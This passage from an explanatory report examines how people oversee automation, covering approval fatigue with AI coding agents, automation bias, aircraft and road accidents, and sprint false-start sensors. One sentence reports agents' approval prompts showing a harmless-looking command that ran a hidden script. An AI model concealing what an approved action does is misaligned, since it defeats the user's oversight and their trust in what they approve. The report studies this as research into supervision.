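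The reliability a machine needs depends on the stakes too. One error in 10,000 is excellent for a machine that calls balls in or out, but it would be alarming for one that decides whether a train may enter an occupied section of track. The owner also needs evidence that the machine has reached the required level, which may take thousands of tests.

Choosing a poor tool to keep people alert seems to be the weakest remedy, because it is certain to add errors and the extra vigilance may not last. People can also become too suspicious of a system. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes reject its advice even though it does better than they do.

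### Approving the work of AI systems

The older experiments mostly tested whether people notice a fault on a display, but people who supervise current AI systems often have to approve one piece of work after another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with these systems, for example in medical diagnosis, and that its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

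Programmers provide some of the most detailed evidence because they leave records of their work. AI coding agents can write and change software from a short request, and a human reviewer often decides whether to accept the result. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of such changes over about seven months.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
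|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Over a similar period, reviewers became less likely to approve human-written code in the same projects, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the pattern best, because reviewers who were only learning that the agents deserved more trust would have kept inspecting the agents' code as closely as before.

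That argument is weaker than it looks, because a careful reviewer also writes fewer comments when there is less to criticise. All four of the main agents were updated during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the code improved. They acknowledge that if it did, the rising approvals could be rational. The results are consistent with reviewers becoming complacent over several months of real work, but they would look much the same if the agents were improving.

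There is stronger evidence that frequent requests for approval wear people out. Many agents ask before they run a command on the user's computer, which puts them at level 5 on the ten-level scale. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a harmless-looking command that ran a hidden script. Because the reports cover only problems, they can't show how often automatic approval works well.

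The students in Skitka's cockpit experiments could not change the system they were given, so the experiments could not show whether users would remove the human decision themselves. A programmer who is tired of approving can do that with one setting. A designer may choose level 5 to keep a person in charge, but users may move the system to level 7 within hours.

Giving people time to investigate may not be enough either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one, participants became more confident in the system's answers after looking for information online, even when the answers were wrong. They may have searched for reasons to agree with an answer they had already seen.

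### Making people check

One way to avoid this is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the computer's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs on 199 participants, who were helping to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants were less likely to follow wrong advice with these designs than when the computer only explained its advice. But they disliked the designs that worked best, so many staff would probably turn them off if their employer let them.

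The larger drawback is the time that independent judgements take. Suppose a reviewer has 200 cases a day and needs one minute to check the machine's answer, or three minutes to form an independent judgement first. Judging every case independently would lengthen the working day from 3 hours 20 minutes to 10 hours. A manager could ask for independent judgements only on the 40 cases where the machine's confidence is lowest, which would bring the total to 4 hours 40 minutes. That catches errors only if they are among those 40 cases, and a machine that treats snow as a sign of a wolf may give wrong answers with high confidence.

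Showing the machine's uncertainty to the person who decides takes less time. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, as Jovchevski and colleagues report it, people are more prone to automation bias when they don't learn how confident the machine is in each case. The displayed confidence has to be accurate, though. If a system shows 99% confidence but is wrong one time in ten, the display will draw people's attention away from its mistakes.

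The evidence is mixed on whether accountability helps people catch automation's mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots formally accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel accountable. Some pilots falsely remembered seeing confirming signals. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. Professional pilots presumably feel accountable already, so there may have been less room for improvement among them. Even where accountability helps, it does so by making people check, which a pilot with one second left can't do.

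Another remedy is to return control to the operator occasionally. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists this among the known ways to prevent complacency. Doing the task also keeps the operator in practice. However, the operator may do it less well than the machine, and each transfer of control risks surprise and confusion.

When none of these remedies works in the time available, it may be possible to give people more time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how programmers supervise coding agents, proposes that agents save checkpoints so that users can undo unwanted changes. Users could then catch a mistake even after pressing "approve", as long as the damage had not yet spread. The study also suggests letting low-risk actions proceed automatically and asking people only about risky ones, so that they see fewer prompts and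 have more reason to read each one. Sport can often allow more time too. After a recall, the starter can form an opinion from what he or she saw, and only then look at the sensor's trace. Nobody has found a similar way to give a driver more time when a car is about to hit a lorry.

### What a laboratory can't reproduce

Failures are far more common in experiments than in service. Skitka's students met 12 mistakes in about 67 minutes, or one every five or six minutes, because researchers can't wait years for a machine to go wrong. If a cockpit system gives a crew one dangerously wrong instruction in ten years, a study of 100 such moments would need a thousand crew-years of flying. In experiments with more realistic reliability, where people watched for a single failure over three sessions, their monitoring was severely impaired and got worse with experience. The usual laboratory figures therefore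 probably overstate how well people catch mistakes in service.

Studies of automation bias may be too pessimistic about people who know and care about their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, and the studies that did find it in such experts found much weaker evidence. Experts can still show the bias, as the pilots who shut down the wrong engine did, though they knew they were in a simulator.

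Takeover experiments have a similar difficulty. Participants know they are in a study of automated driving, and most will guess that they will have to take over at some point, whereas a commuter who has made the same trip 300 times without an alarm does not expect to.

Records of real work avoid these problems but usually can't show which decisions were wrong, as with the code reviewers. Airport security partly solves this with software that sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, so the employer can check whether the screener spots it during real work. But the fake weapons also keep screeners alert, so the results can't show how well screeners would do if they only had real weapons to find.

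## What aircraft and road accidents show

Accidents in service involve the rare, unexpected failures that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Aircraft and test cars record what their systems detected and what their operators did, so investigators can often reconstruct the last minute almost second by second. This section compares four well-documented cases by asking who had the authority to act, what they lacked, how much time they had, and what changed afterwards.

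| Accident | Who had authority | What was lacking | Time available | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, 2002 | The pilots | A clear rule for choosing between two instructions | 36 seconds | Pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system |
| Tempe, 2018 | The safety driver, once there was an emergency | Any alarm until the last fifth of a second | 5.6 seconds from first detection | The car may brake hard by itself, and a second person rides in it |
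| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Flight-control software, unless the pilots cut it off | A correct sensor reading, and pilots who knew about the software | About six and a half minutes | The software needs two sensors to agree and acts only once |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019 | The same software | A correct sensor reading | Less than six minutes | The same |

### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a cargo Boeing 757 and a passenger Tupolev 154 were flying on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also had a collision-avoidance system. When two such systems detect a likely collision, they coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

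Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders, the radio and the radar. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both systems alert their crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | The systems instruct the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's pilot starts to descend |
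| 34 | The Boeing's crew switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent to Zurich |
| 8 | The Tupolev's system instructs its crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

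All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The pilots had the final decision and, for such an emergency, plenty of time. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds of the system's instruction, and this crew had 36 seconds. But the captain had already ordered the descent when the system's instruction to climb came, so he had to choose between the controller and the system. The pilot flying hesitated and, after 6 seconds, pulled back on the controls, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. He pushed forward again when the controller repeated the order to descend.

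The controller knew less than either crew. His equipment didn't show the collision-avoidance systems' instructions, and he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was on their left. He was working alone because a colleague had gone to rest. According to the BFU, his employer had tolerated this practice for years on quiet nights.

Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. Under the systems' plan, one aircraft would have gone up and the other down. Under the controller's, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed more than 1,000 feet below it, if nothing else had changed. The aircraft collided because one crew followed its system and the other followed the controller. A fixed rule is needed, even if the systems' instructions are no better than the controller's, because the two crews have to choose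 the same plan and have no time to consult each other.

In 2002 the rules were inconsistent about whether pilots should follow the system or the controller when their instructions conflicted. After the accident, the broadcaster DW reported that European officials cited an International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) document under which pilots should follow the system, while Russian officials said their pilots were expected to weigh both instructions. Albright, in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, says that US rules clearly favoured the system but that ICAO's regulations didn't address the conflict. The BFU found the various rules and manuals incomplete and partly contradictory, which explains how both sides could believe they were right. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, it argued that the system's whole design requires pilots to follow its instructions, even if that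 means departing from the controller's orders.

A near-collision in Japan in January 2001 had been a warning. A trainee controller gave one of two Japan Airlines aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, an instruction that conflicted with the one from its collision-avoidance system. According to Albright, the aircraft missed each other by 35 feet, and only because the pilots saw each other. In 2003, after the second case, ICAO changed its procedures to state that pilots must follow the system even when a controller tells them otherwise.

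### Whether pilots comply

Under a rule of this kind, pilots still fly the aircraft but lose most of their discretion. The rule also works only if they obey it promptly. In 2007, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported that, in radar monitoring around Boston, only about one pilot response in eight was as quick and firm as the system's designers had assumed. Most of the others were in the right direction but slower or gentler, and nearly a quarter were in the wrong direction.

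Many of the pilots in those figures probably weren't in danger. Near a busy airport, the system can issue an instruction about an aircraft that the pilot can see and that is about to level off. A pilot who ignores the instruction may be right that the aircraft will level off and still create a risk, because the other crew's instruction is based on both crews complying. Radar data also can't show how the same pilots would have responded to a real threat at night.

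Airbus has since offered an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre itself unless the pilots disconnect it. This moves the system from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale. It removes the slow and weak responses, but pilots can still refuse the manoeuvre.

### Six seconds in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, and one safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's record.

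| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and finally bicycle |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
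| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car prepares to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The driver takes hold of the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 63 km/h |

The sensors worked, but every time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of how she had been moving and treated her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

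Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay deliberately, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When a hazard called for harder or more sudden braking than they allowed, the software waited one second so that it could verify the hazard or the driver could take over. It gave the driver no alert during that second. Afterwards it braked as hard as permitted only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it alerted the driver and slowed gently. The design therefore gave the driver the authority to act when the least time remained, without any signal that she had it.

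The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. If it had immediately braked at its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at roughly 28 km/h. But Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would have hit her at about 56 km/h, not much lower than the actual speed. These rough figures ignore any delay in the brakes, but they suggest that by then the second in which braking was suppressed was only part of the problem; the better opportunity came in the four seconds before it.

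The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Prosecutors later charged her, but the investigators also criticised Uber, which had removed the second person from its test cars and rarely checked the video of its drivers. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. People stop watching in those conditions, and Uber had no effective measures to prevent it.

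The car also had a simpler detector that might have saved the woman. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted automatic emergency braking designed to prevent such collisions, but engineers had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said that the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and that there was no way to determine which system had authority over the brakes if both sent commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, the car with its braking system active avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

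Uber changed most of this. Its software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it could brake hard to make a crash less severe as well as to prevent one. The company also put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019), although that is easier to achieve when engineers already know which crash they are trying to prevent.

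### What the 737 MAX pilots didn't know

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted first and the pilots had to stop it. When the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up, and the single sensor it used showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It did this without the pilots' approval and without alerting them.

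On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The test after installation hadn't revealed the error. A stall warning on the captain's side started as the nose lifted and continued for most of the flight. The two pilots' instruments also showed different speeds and heights.

About two minutes after take-off, the flaps reached the fully retracted position and the nose-down trim ran for 10 seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which happened to disable MCAS, though nothing on the recordings suggests that the crew knew this. Two and a half minutes later the flaps retracted once more, and MCAS started again in the same second. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) lists the loss of "mode awareness", when people lose track of which functions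 are active, among the main pitfalls of automation. The Lion Air pilots had an extreme form of this problem because they had never heard of MCAS.

Over the next six and a half minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down about 26 times. For more than five minutes, the captain countered each push by trimming the nose back up with a switch on his control column. Then he asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's corrections were shorter, mostly lasting one or two seconds, while those from MCAS lasted as many as eight, and the trim moved steadily towards nose-down. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. All 189 people on board died.

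The pilots had six minutes, a long time compared with Tempe or Überlingen, and could have stopped MCAS permanently by cutting the electrical power to the trim. But they had no reason to try this, because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS, and the symptoms pointed to several faults. The first officer also spent much of the flight finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed while answering air traffic control.

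A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They did cut off the trim, and landed safely in Jakarta. In their written report, they mentioned some of the faults but left out the stall warning and the cut-off, which might have alerted the next crew or the mechanics.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to EAIB's *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (2022), the aircraft pitched down four times without any command from the crew and hit the ground six minutes after take-off. Ethiopia's investigators blamed a false reading from a single sensor. By then, pilots were supposed to know about the software that pitched the aircraft down. The crew cut off power to the trim, but they couldn't move the tail by hand at high speed and evidently switched the power back on.

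Investigators still disagree about the second crash. The NTSB argued that something, probably a bird, had knocked off part of the sensor. It also called it misleading to say that crews lacked information, because Boeing had sent it to every 737 MAX operator four months earlier. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, from France's BEA, lists inappropriate actions by the crew alongside the sensor damage and MCAS. These accounts can all be true. An airline can receive the information without its pilots being able to recognise the fault and deal with it while an alarm is sounding, and a bird strike is a foreseeable cause of sensor failure.

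Boeing changed the software so that MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. It also revised the manuals and training. One broken sensor can now disable MCAS, but this is a sensible trade because pilots can fly far more safely without it than when it activates wrongly and they have to counteract it.

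The crashes are a serious warning to anyone who wants machines to act alone, but they count more against some such machines than others. An engineer who designs automatic trips for pressure tanks would have objected to MCAS because a single sensor could trigger it, it could repeat its action without limit, and that action wasn't safe in nearly every case. Pushing the nose down close to the ground can kill everyone on board. The crashes are an even stronger warning against keeping operators uninformed, because Boeing's design relied on pilots as the backup, and they needed to know about MCAS to fill that role.

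### When the machine intervened in time

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns because the force drains blood from the brain. They can also become disoriented, or concentrate on a target and forget the ground. Since 2014 the US Air Force's F-16s have had an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, a working version of the level 6 device that Inagaki described. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain, waits until almost no time remains to avoid a crash, then rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

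Its designers ranked their requirements in an unusual order: first do no harm, second do not impede the pilot, and only third avoid collisions. The system waits until the last moment to act, which serves the second aim because a competent pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up by then. In 2016 it rescued a student who had passed out in a turn and was diving at high speed while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, and those who had passed out would have died if it had waited for their approval.

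Automatic emergency braking is a much more common example. Inagaki and Sheridan's model predicted that braking would prevent more accidents than a warning alone, and crash data support this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared cars with these systems to the same models without them. Warnings alone reduced the rate of crashes into the car in front by 27%, while warnings with automatic braking reduced it by 50%. Adding braking therefore prevented nearly a third of the crashes that would have happened with warnings alone.

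The institute's results for pedestrians were weaker. Cars that could detect pedestrians had about 27% fewer crashes with them overall, but no measurable reduction on dark roads without street lighting, where people also see badly.

False braking is harder to measure. In 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation of about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 drivers complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. That is one complaint for every 6,100 cars, but most drivers who feel a brief, harmless jolt don't report it, so the true rate must be higher.

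False alarms are also at issue in the dispute over making automatic brakes compulsory. In 2024 the regulator issued a rule that requires nearly all new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking by September 2029. They must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The regulator estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The main carmakers' association had argued that, to meet the standard, cars would have to brake so early that drivers behind might run into them, and in January 2025 it challenged the rule in court. Both sides accept that the machine should have the authority to brake, but they disagree about the threshold at which it should do so.

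An automatic landing system goes further, because it takes over the rest of the flight. Garmin's version, for small aircraft, chooses an airport, radios air traffic control in a synthetic voice and lands without help. Its designers had in mind a passenger whose pilot has collapsed, but its first use in a real emergency, in December 2025, was on a twin-engine aircraft with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft lost cabin pressure over the mountains of Colorado, and the system switched itself on, as it should when the cabin air becomes too thin. The pilots put on their oxygen masks and were able to fly, but they left the system on and monitored it until the aircraft landed safely near Denver.

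According to the operator, the pilots were in cloud and icing conditions above high ground and didn't know why the pressure had failed. They could have taken over at any time. The Royal Australian Air Force, which uses the landing as a lesson for its personnel, says that trusted automation preserved "human decision space when seconds matter". That seems fair here, because the system gave the pilots time to consider whether to leave it in control, and few of the people in the earlier cases had that time.

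### Rescues that nobody counts

Adding up such cases can't show whether people or machines perform better, because accidents are a biased sample of what both do. Investigators examine flights that crash. When a pilot corrects a faulty system and lands, the only record may be a line in a maintenance log, as it was the night before Lion Air 610 crashed. When a car brakes in time to avoid a collision, no one investigates.

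To work out how often crews correct automation faults, investigators need to count the endangered flights that landed safely as well as the crashes. Ten aircraft would crash if faults endangered 1,000 flights and crews saved 990, but also if faults endangered only 20 and crews saved ten. The crews would have caught 99% of the faults in the first case and 50% in the second, yet in both cases the accident reports would describe ten crews that failed to correct the machine.

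The same bias affects the machine's record. A machine that prevents an accident usually leaves less evidence than one that causes an accident. The F-16's system is an exception because it records each rescue. Even there, the count of saved pilots doesn't show how many would have recovered by themselves a moment later, which is much harder to judge for a student who was slow to react than for one who was unconscious.

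Few of the comparisons have a denominator, a count of all the occasions on which the same thing might have happened. The braking studies have the best one, since they compare crash rates among cars with and without the system. The Boston study of pilots' compliance also has one, because it counted responses of every kind, but it doesn't show how many of the pilots who disobeyed were in danger. For the 737 MAX, airlines know how many flights the aircraft made, but not how often crews met a similar fault and dealt with it. The single successful automatic landing shows that the system can work, but provides almost no evidence of how often it would.

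Uber's test cars had driven the 18-kilometre loop where the Tempe death happened about 50,000 times, or roughly 900,000 kilometres. At the average American rate of about 0.7 deaths per 100 million kilometres, human drivers would cause about 0.006 deaths over that distance, so one death looks terrible. But the route was chosen for this calculation because somebody died on it, and the calculation leaves out Uber's other routes and the other cities where it was testing. It also covers the car and its safety driver together, so it can't show which of them was the weaker part.

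Confidential reporting systems like the one Billings helped to set up at NASA recover some of the successes missing from accident records, because pilots who solved a problem can describe it without risking their jobs. The reports are a good way to learn that a fault exists, but they can't show how often it occurs, since nobody knows how many pilots had the same problem and didn't report it.

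## Sprint starts: the sensor, the threshold and the starter

At a major championship, equipment on the starting blocks times every sprinter's reaction in every race, including the starts that nobody disputes. This gives sprint officials the complete record that accident investigators lack. Even so, people have argued about false starts for years, and much of the argument concerns the reaction-time threshold, which officials at the track have no authority to change.

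### From the gun to the card

An elite sprint start goes like this:

1. The starter says "Set", waits until every sprinter is still, and fires an electronic gun. No rule fixes the length of the wait, so sprinters can't safely guess when the gun will come.
2. The gun starts a clock and sends its sound to a loudspeaker behind each sprinter.
3. The sprinters push off, and a sensor on each set of blocks measures the force or the acceleration.
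4. A program searches each signal for the moment when the sprinter first responded. The time from the gun to that moment is the reaction time.
5. If a reaction time is below 0.100 seconds, a tone sounds in the headphones of the starter or a recaller, an assistant who also watches for unfair starts.
6. The starter or recaller calls the runners back, usually with a second shot.
7. The starter checks the reaction times and any other information to work out who was responsible.
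8. An assistant raises a red-and-black card in front of that athlete, who is out of the race. If no athlete was at fault, everyone sees a green card and the race starts again.

The loudspeakers matter because officials measure reactions to the millisecond (ms), and the sound of an ordinary gun would reach some sprinters later than others. Lanes are 1.22 metres wide, so the sprinters in lanes 1 and 8 are about 8.5 metres apart. If the starter stood beside lane 1, the sound would reach lane 8 about 25 ms after it reached lane 1.

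Until 2010, officials warned the whole field after the first false start and disqualified whoever made the second, according to The Independent's *What are the false start rules at World Athletics Championships?*. They now disqualify an athlete for a single false start, except in combined events such as the decathlon, where the whole field still gets a warning first. Usain Bolt was disqualified from the 2011 world 100 metres final under the stricter rule.

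### What the officials may decide

World Athletics, the sport's governing body, sets out the procedure in its *Competition Rules*. In the edition with amendments to November 2023, if the starter has fired the gun and then hears the tone, "there shall be a recall". But the tone indicates only "a possible false start", and the relevant officials must use the equipment's evidence "as a resource". World Athletics' *Book of Rules* lists a newer edition, dated July 2026. Scottish Athletics' *Key Rules and Regulations* (2026), taken from the British rule book for 2026–28, has the same wording on all three points and the same limit of 0.100 seconds.

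An athlete makes a false start by starting before "receiving the report of the gun", which is a matter for "the judgement of the Starter". Starting means making a movement that includes or leads to a foot leaving the blocks or a hand leaving the ground. The figure of 0.100 appears only in the separate rule about the headphones, as the setting for the tone.

Under the rules, the starter judges whether an athlete moved too soon, with some help from a machine, but in practice the starter's freedom to disagree with the machine depends on whether it indicated a false start.

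| What happens | What the officials may do |
|---|---|
| The tone sounds after the gun | They must recall the race |
| The tone sounds, but no athlete was to blame for the bad start | They show everyone a green card |
| The tone sounds, and the athlete charged protests at once | The referee may let the athlete run "under protest", within narrow limits |
| No tone sounds, but the starter is sure someone was moving before the gun | They recall the race and disqualify the athlete |
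| No tone sounds, but a block slips | They recall the race and penalise nobody |
| Nobody recalls the race, and a finisher complains about a rival's start | The referee may disqualify the rival afterwards or order a new race |

The officials can order a recall without a signal from the machine, but they can't withhold one when it signals a false start, much like reactor operators under the British guidance on safety systems.

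The starter's extra power is useful because the sensor doesn't detect every unfair start. In a "rolling start", a sprinter rises into the set position so slowly and continuously that the movement carries on into the race. The sprinter's hands and feet might stay in place until the gun. World Athletics considers the starter the best judge of this, because only the starter knows where their finger was on the trigger when the movement began.

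At larger meetings, a Start Referee oversees the starter and can overrule a false-start decision. World Athletics strengthened this position in November 2025. *Wijzigingen in de competitie- en technische reglementen* (2025), a Dutch version of its amendments, gives the Start Referee the final say on starts and has a Video Referee settle other disagreements between referees. The amendments also made appeal juries optional at major competitions, so athletes lose a stage of appeal where organisers don't appoint one. France is keeping its jury for national championships, according to FFA's *Procès-verbal COTN N° 1* (2026), the minutes of a French officials' committee.

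### Devon Allen's thousandth of a second

Devon Allen was the fastest 110 metres hurdler in the world in 2022. In his semi-final at that year's World Championships in Eugene, Oregon, the system recorded a reaction time of 0.101 seconds, which was legal. In the final it recorded 0.099, and officials disqualified him. Allen had expected a green card, and Weir's *False starts reconsidered* quotes him as saying he knew "for a fact" that he hadn't reacted until he heard the gun.

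Nobody at the track had to decide whether to believe Allen. The rule at the time barred an athlete from running under protest against a certified system's reading unless the reading was obviously inaccurate, and 0.099 doesn't look inaccurate for an athlete who had just recorded 0.101. People made the final decision and raised the card, but the limit had already determined the result. The former sprinter Michael Johnson, whom Weir also quotes, said that Allen had been robbed by an outdated rule and not by the officials, who couldn't simply disregard it.

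Authority over Allen's race lay with the people who set the limit, which dates from the early 1990s, and those who designed the program that detects when a push begins. The designers' influence is easy to overlook. If a software update made the program detect every push 5 ms sooner, it would disqualify the same athletes as raising the limit from 100 to 105 ms, without the governing body voting on it. Engineers have the same kind of advance control over a reactor's protection system. But everyone can see that no operator approves the reactor's shutdown, whereas the starter's presence makes a preset result look like a judgement made on the day.

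In May 2023 World Athletics gave the referee a little more freedom to let an athlete run under protest against a certified system's reading. Athletics Ireland's *World Athletics Rule Changes 2023* (2023) shows that the new rule replaced a mandatory ban with wording that this "should not" be allowed. New guidance added that when a reaction time is close to the limit, the movement may be hardly visible. If the referee thought the evidence needed more study, as it might well for a hurdler with a reading of 0.099, the athlete could run and officials could settle the matter afterwards.

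The British rule book for 2026–28, which reproduces World Athletics' rules, is stricter still. It uses "shall not" and omits the passage about readings close to the limit. Under that text, a referee could let an athlete in Allen's position run only after finding the reading obviously inaccurate. An athlete who does run under protest is shown a red-and-white card.

There is a strong practical argument for letting athletes run under protest. If officials wrongly exclude an athlete, they can offer a solo run later to record a time, which may be enough in a heat but is a poor substitute for a final. If they let the athlete run and then uphold the false-start charge, they can remove the athlete from the results. The other finalists lose a little certainty, and perhaps some concentration, but they still have their race.

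However, the provision helps only when the reading is in doubt. If Allen had run under protest, officials could have studied the signal from his blocks and checked that the equipment was working. If they had confirmed the reading of 0.099 seconds, he would still have been below the limit.

### Why scientists want to move the limit both ways

The limit is based on the assumption that nobody can react to the gun within a tenth of a second, and that anyone who seems to must have guessed. Scientists have criticised it both as too low and as too high.

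In *Effects of false-start disqualification rules on response-times of elite-standard sprinters*, Brosnan, Hayes and Harrison (2017) analysed all available reaction times from World and European Championships between 1999 and 2014. They fitted a bell-shaped curve with a long tail on the slow side, because a sprinter can react much more slowly than usual but only slightly faster. From this curve, they proposed false-start limits of 115 ms for men and 119 ms for women. They concluded that some false starts could be going undetected under the existing rule.

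Laboratory work, however, suggests a lower threshold. An often-cited 2007 study by Pain and Hibbs put the physiological limit for a simple response to sound at about 73 to 83 ms. Weir mentions Finnish research, reported on World Athletics' website in 2009, that recommended lowering the threshold to about 80 or 85 ms.

Both can be right, because the equipment doesn't time the same thing as the laboratory. A reading has two parts:

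reading = time until the sprinter first responds + delay before the system detects it

Suppose the fastest genuine response takes 80 ms. If the system always needs at least another 35 ms to detect the push, no genuine response can be recorded as less than 115 ms, and a limit of 100 ms lets some guesses through. If the delay can be as short as 10 ms, a sprinter who reacted genuinely can record 90 ms and be disqualified under the same limit. Choosing the right limit therefore requires knowing the delay.

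The delay may also differ between athletes. A hypothetical system registers a response once the push has risen by 200 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kilograms. Two sprinters both begin to push 75 ms after the gun. One builds up force at 10 newtons per millisecond and gets a reading of 95 ms, while the other builds it up at 5 newtons per millisecond and gets 115 ms. Only the first is disqualified, although both responded at the same instant. Several researchers have criticised the certified systems for delaying detection, especially for women. Some of the four-millisecond gap between Brosnan and colleagues' two limits could therefore come from the equipment.

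Their figures may also depend on the rule in force. Sprinters who fear disqualification wait a little longer, so a strict rule can make the fastest recorded reactions slower. A limit based on those records may then be too high for athletes willing to take more risk.

The equipment, or the way that organisers set it up, may also have changed since 2014. Weir reports a count of readings below 115 ms in the men's 100 metres and 110 metres hurdles at successive World Championships:

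| Championship | Readings below 115 ms |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 0 |
| 2013 | 0 |
| 2015 | 0 |
| 2017 | 2 |
| 2019 | 3 |
| 2022 | 25 |

The same company supplied the detection system throughout. Athletes may have improved, but such a sudden improvement is hard to believe, and a change in the system's delay seems at least as likely. The count came from social media and doesn't include the total number of starts, so it can't show which explanation is right. But if the delay had shrunk by 2022, a limit of 115 ms would have been much harsher that year than the older data suggested, and even the 100 ms limit would have become stricter in practice, although the rule hadn't changed.

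*Sprint Start Regulation in Athletics* (2021), a review by researchers in Limerick and Cork, supports the more general criticism. It found little scientific evidence for the 100 ms threshold and no standard way for certified systems to determine when a response has begun.

### Hands before feet

A sprinter's hands respond to the gun before the feet push noticeably against the blocks. In *Contribution of new start information system prototype to the false start detection*, Milloz, Harrison and Hayes compared a certified block system with a prototype that measures the force of the hands on the track. Twenty Irish sprinters of national or international standard each made three valid starts, with a rival in the next lane and accredited starters in charge. Three more starts were false, for a total of 63.

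| Reading from the certified system | Starts | Average, certified system | Average, hand prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 ms | 3 | 39 ms | −37 ms |
| 100 to 119 ms | 10 | 111 ms | 47 ms |
| Above 119 ms | 50 | 150 ms | 76 ms |
| All starts | 63 | 138 ms | 67 ms |

The negative figure means the hands moved before the gun, so the two systems agreed, on average, about the clearest false starts. Overall, the prototype detected a response 71 ms earlier than the certified system, while Allen was disqualified by a margin of 1 ms.

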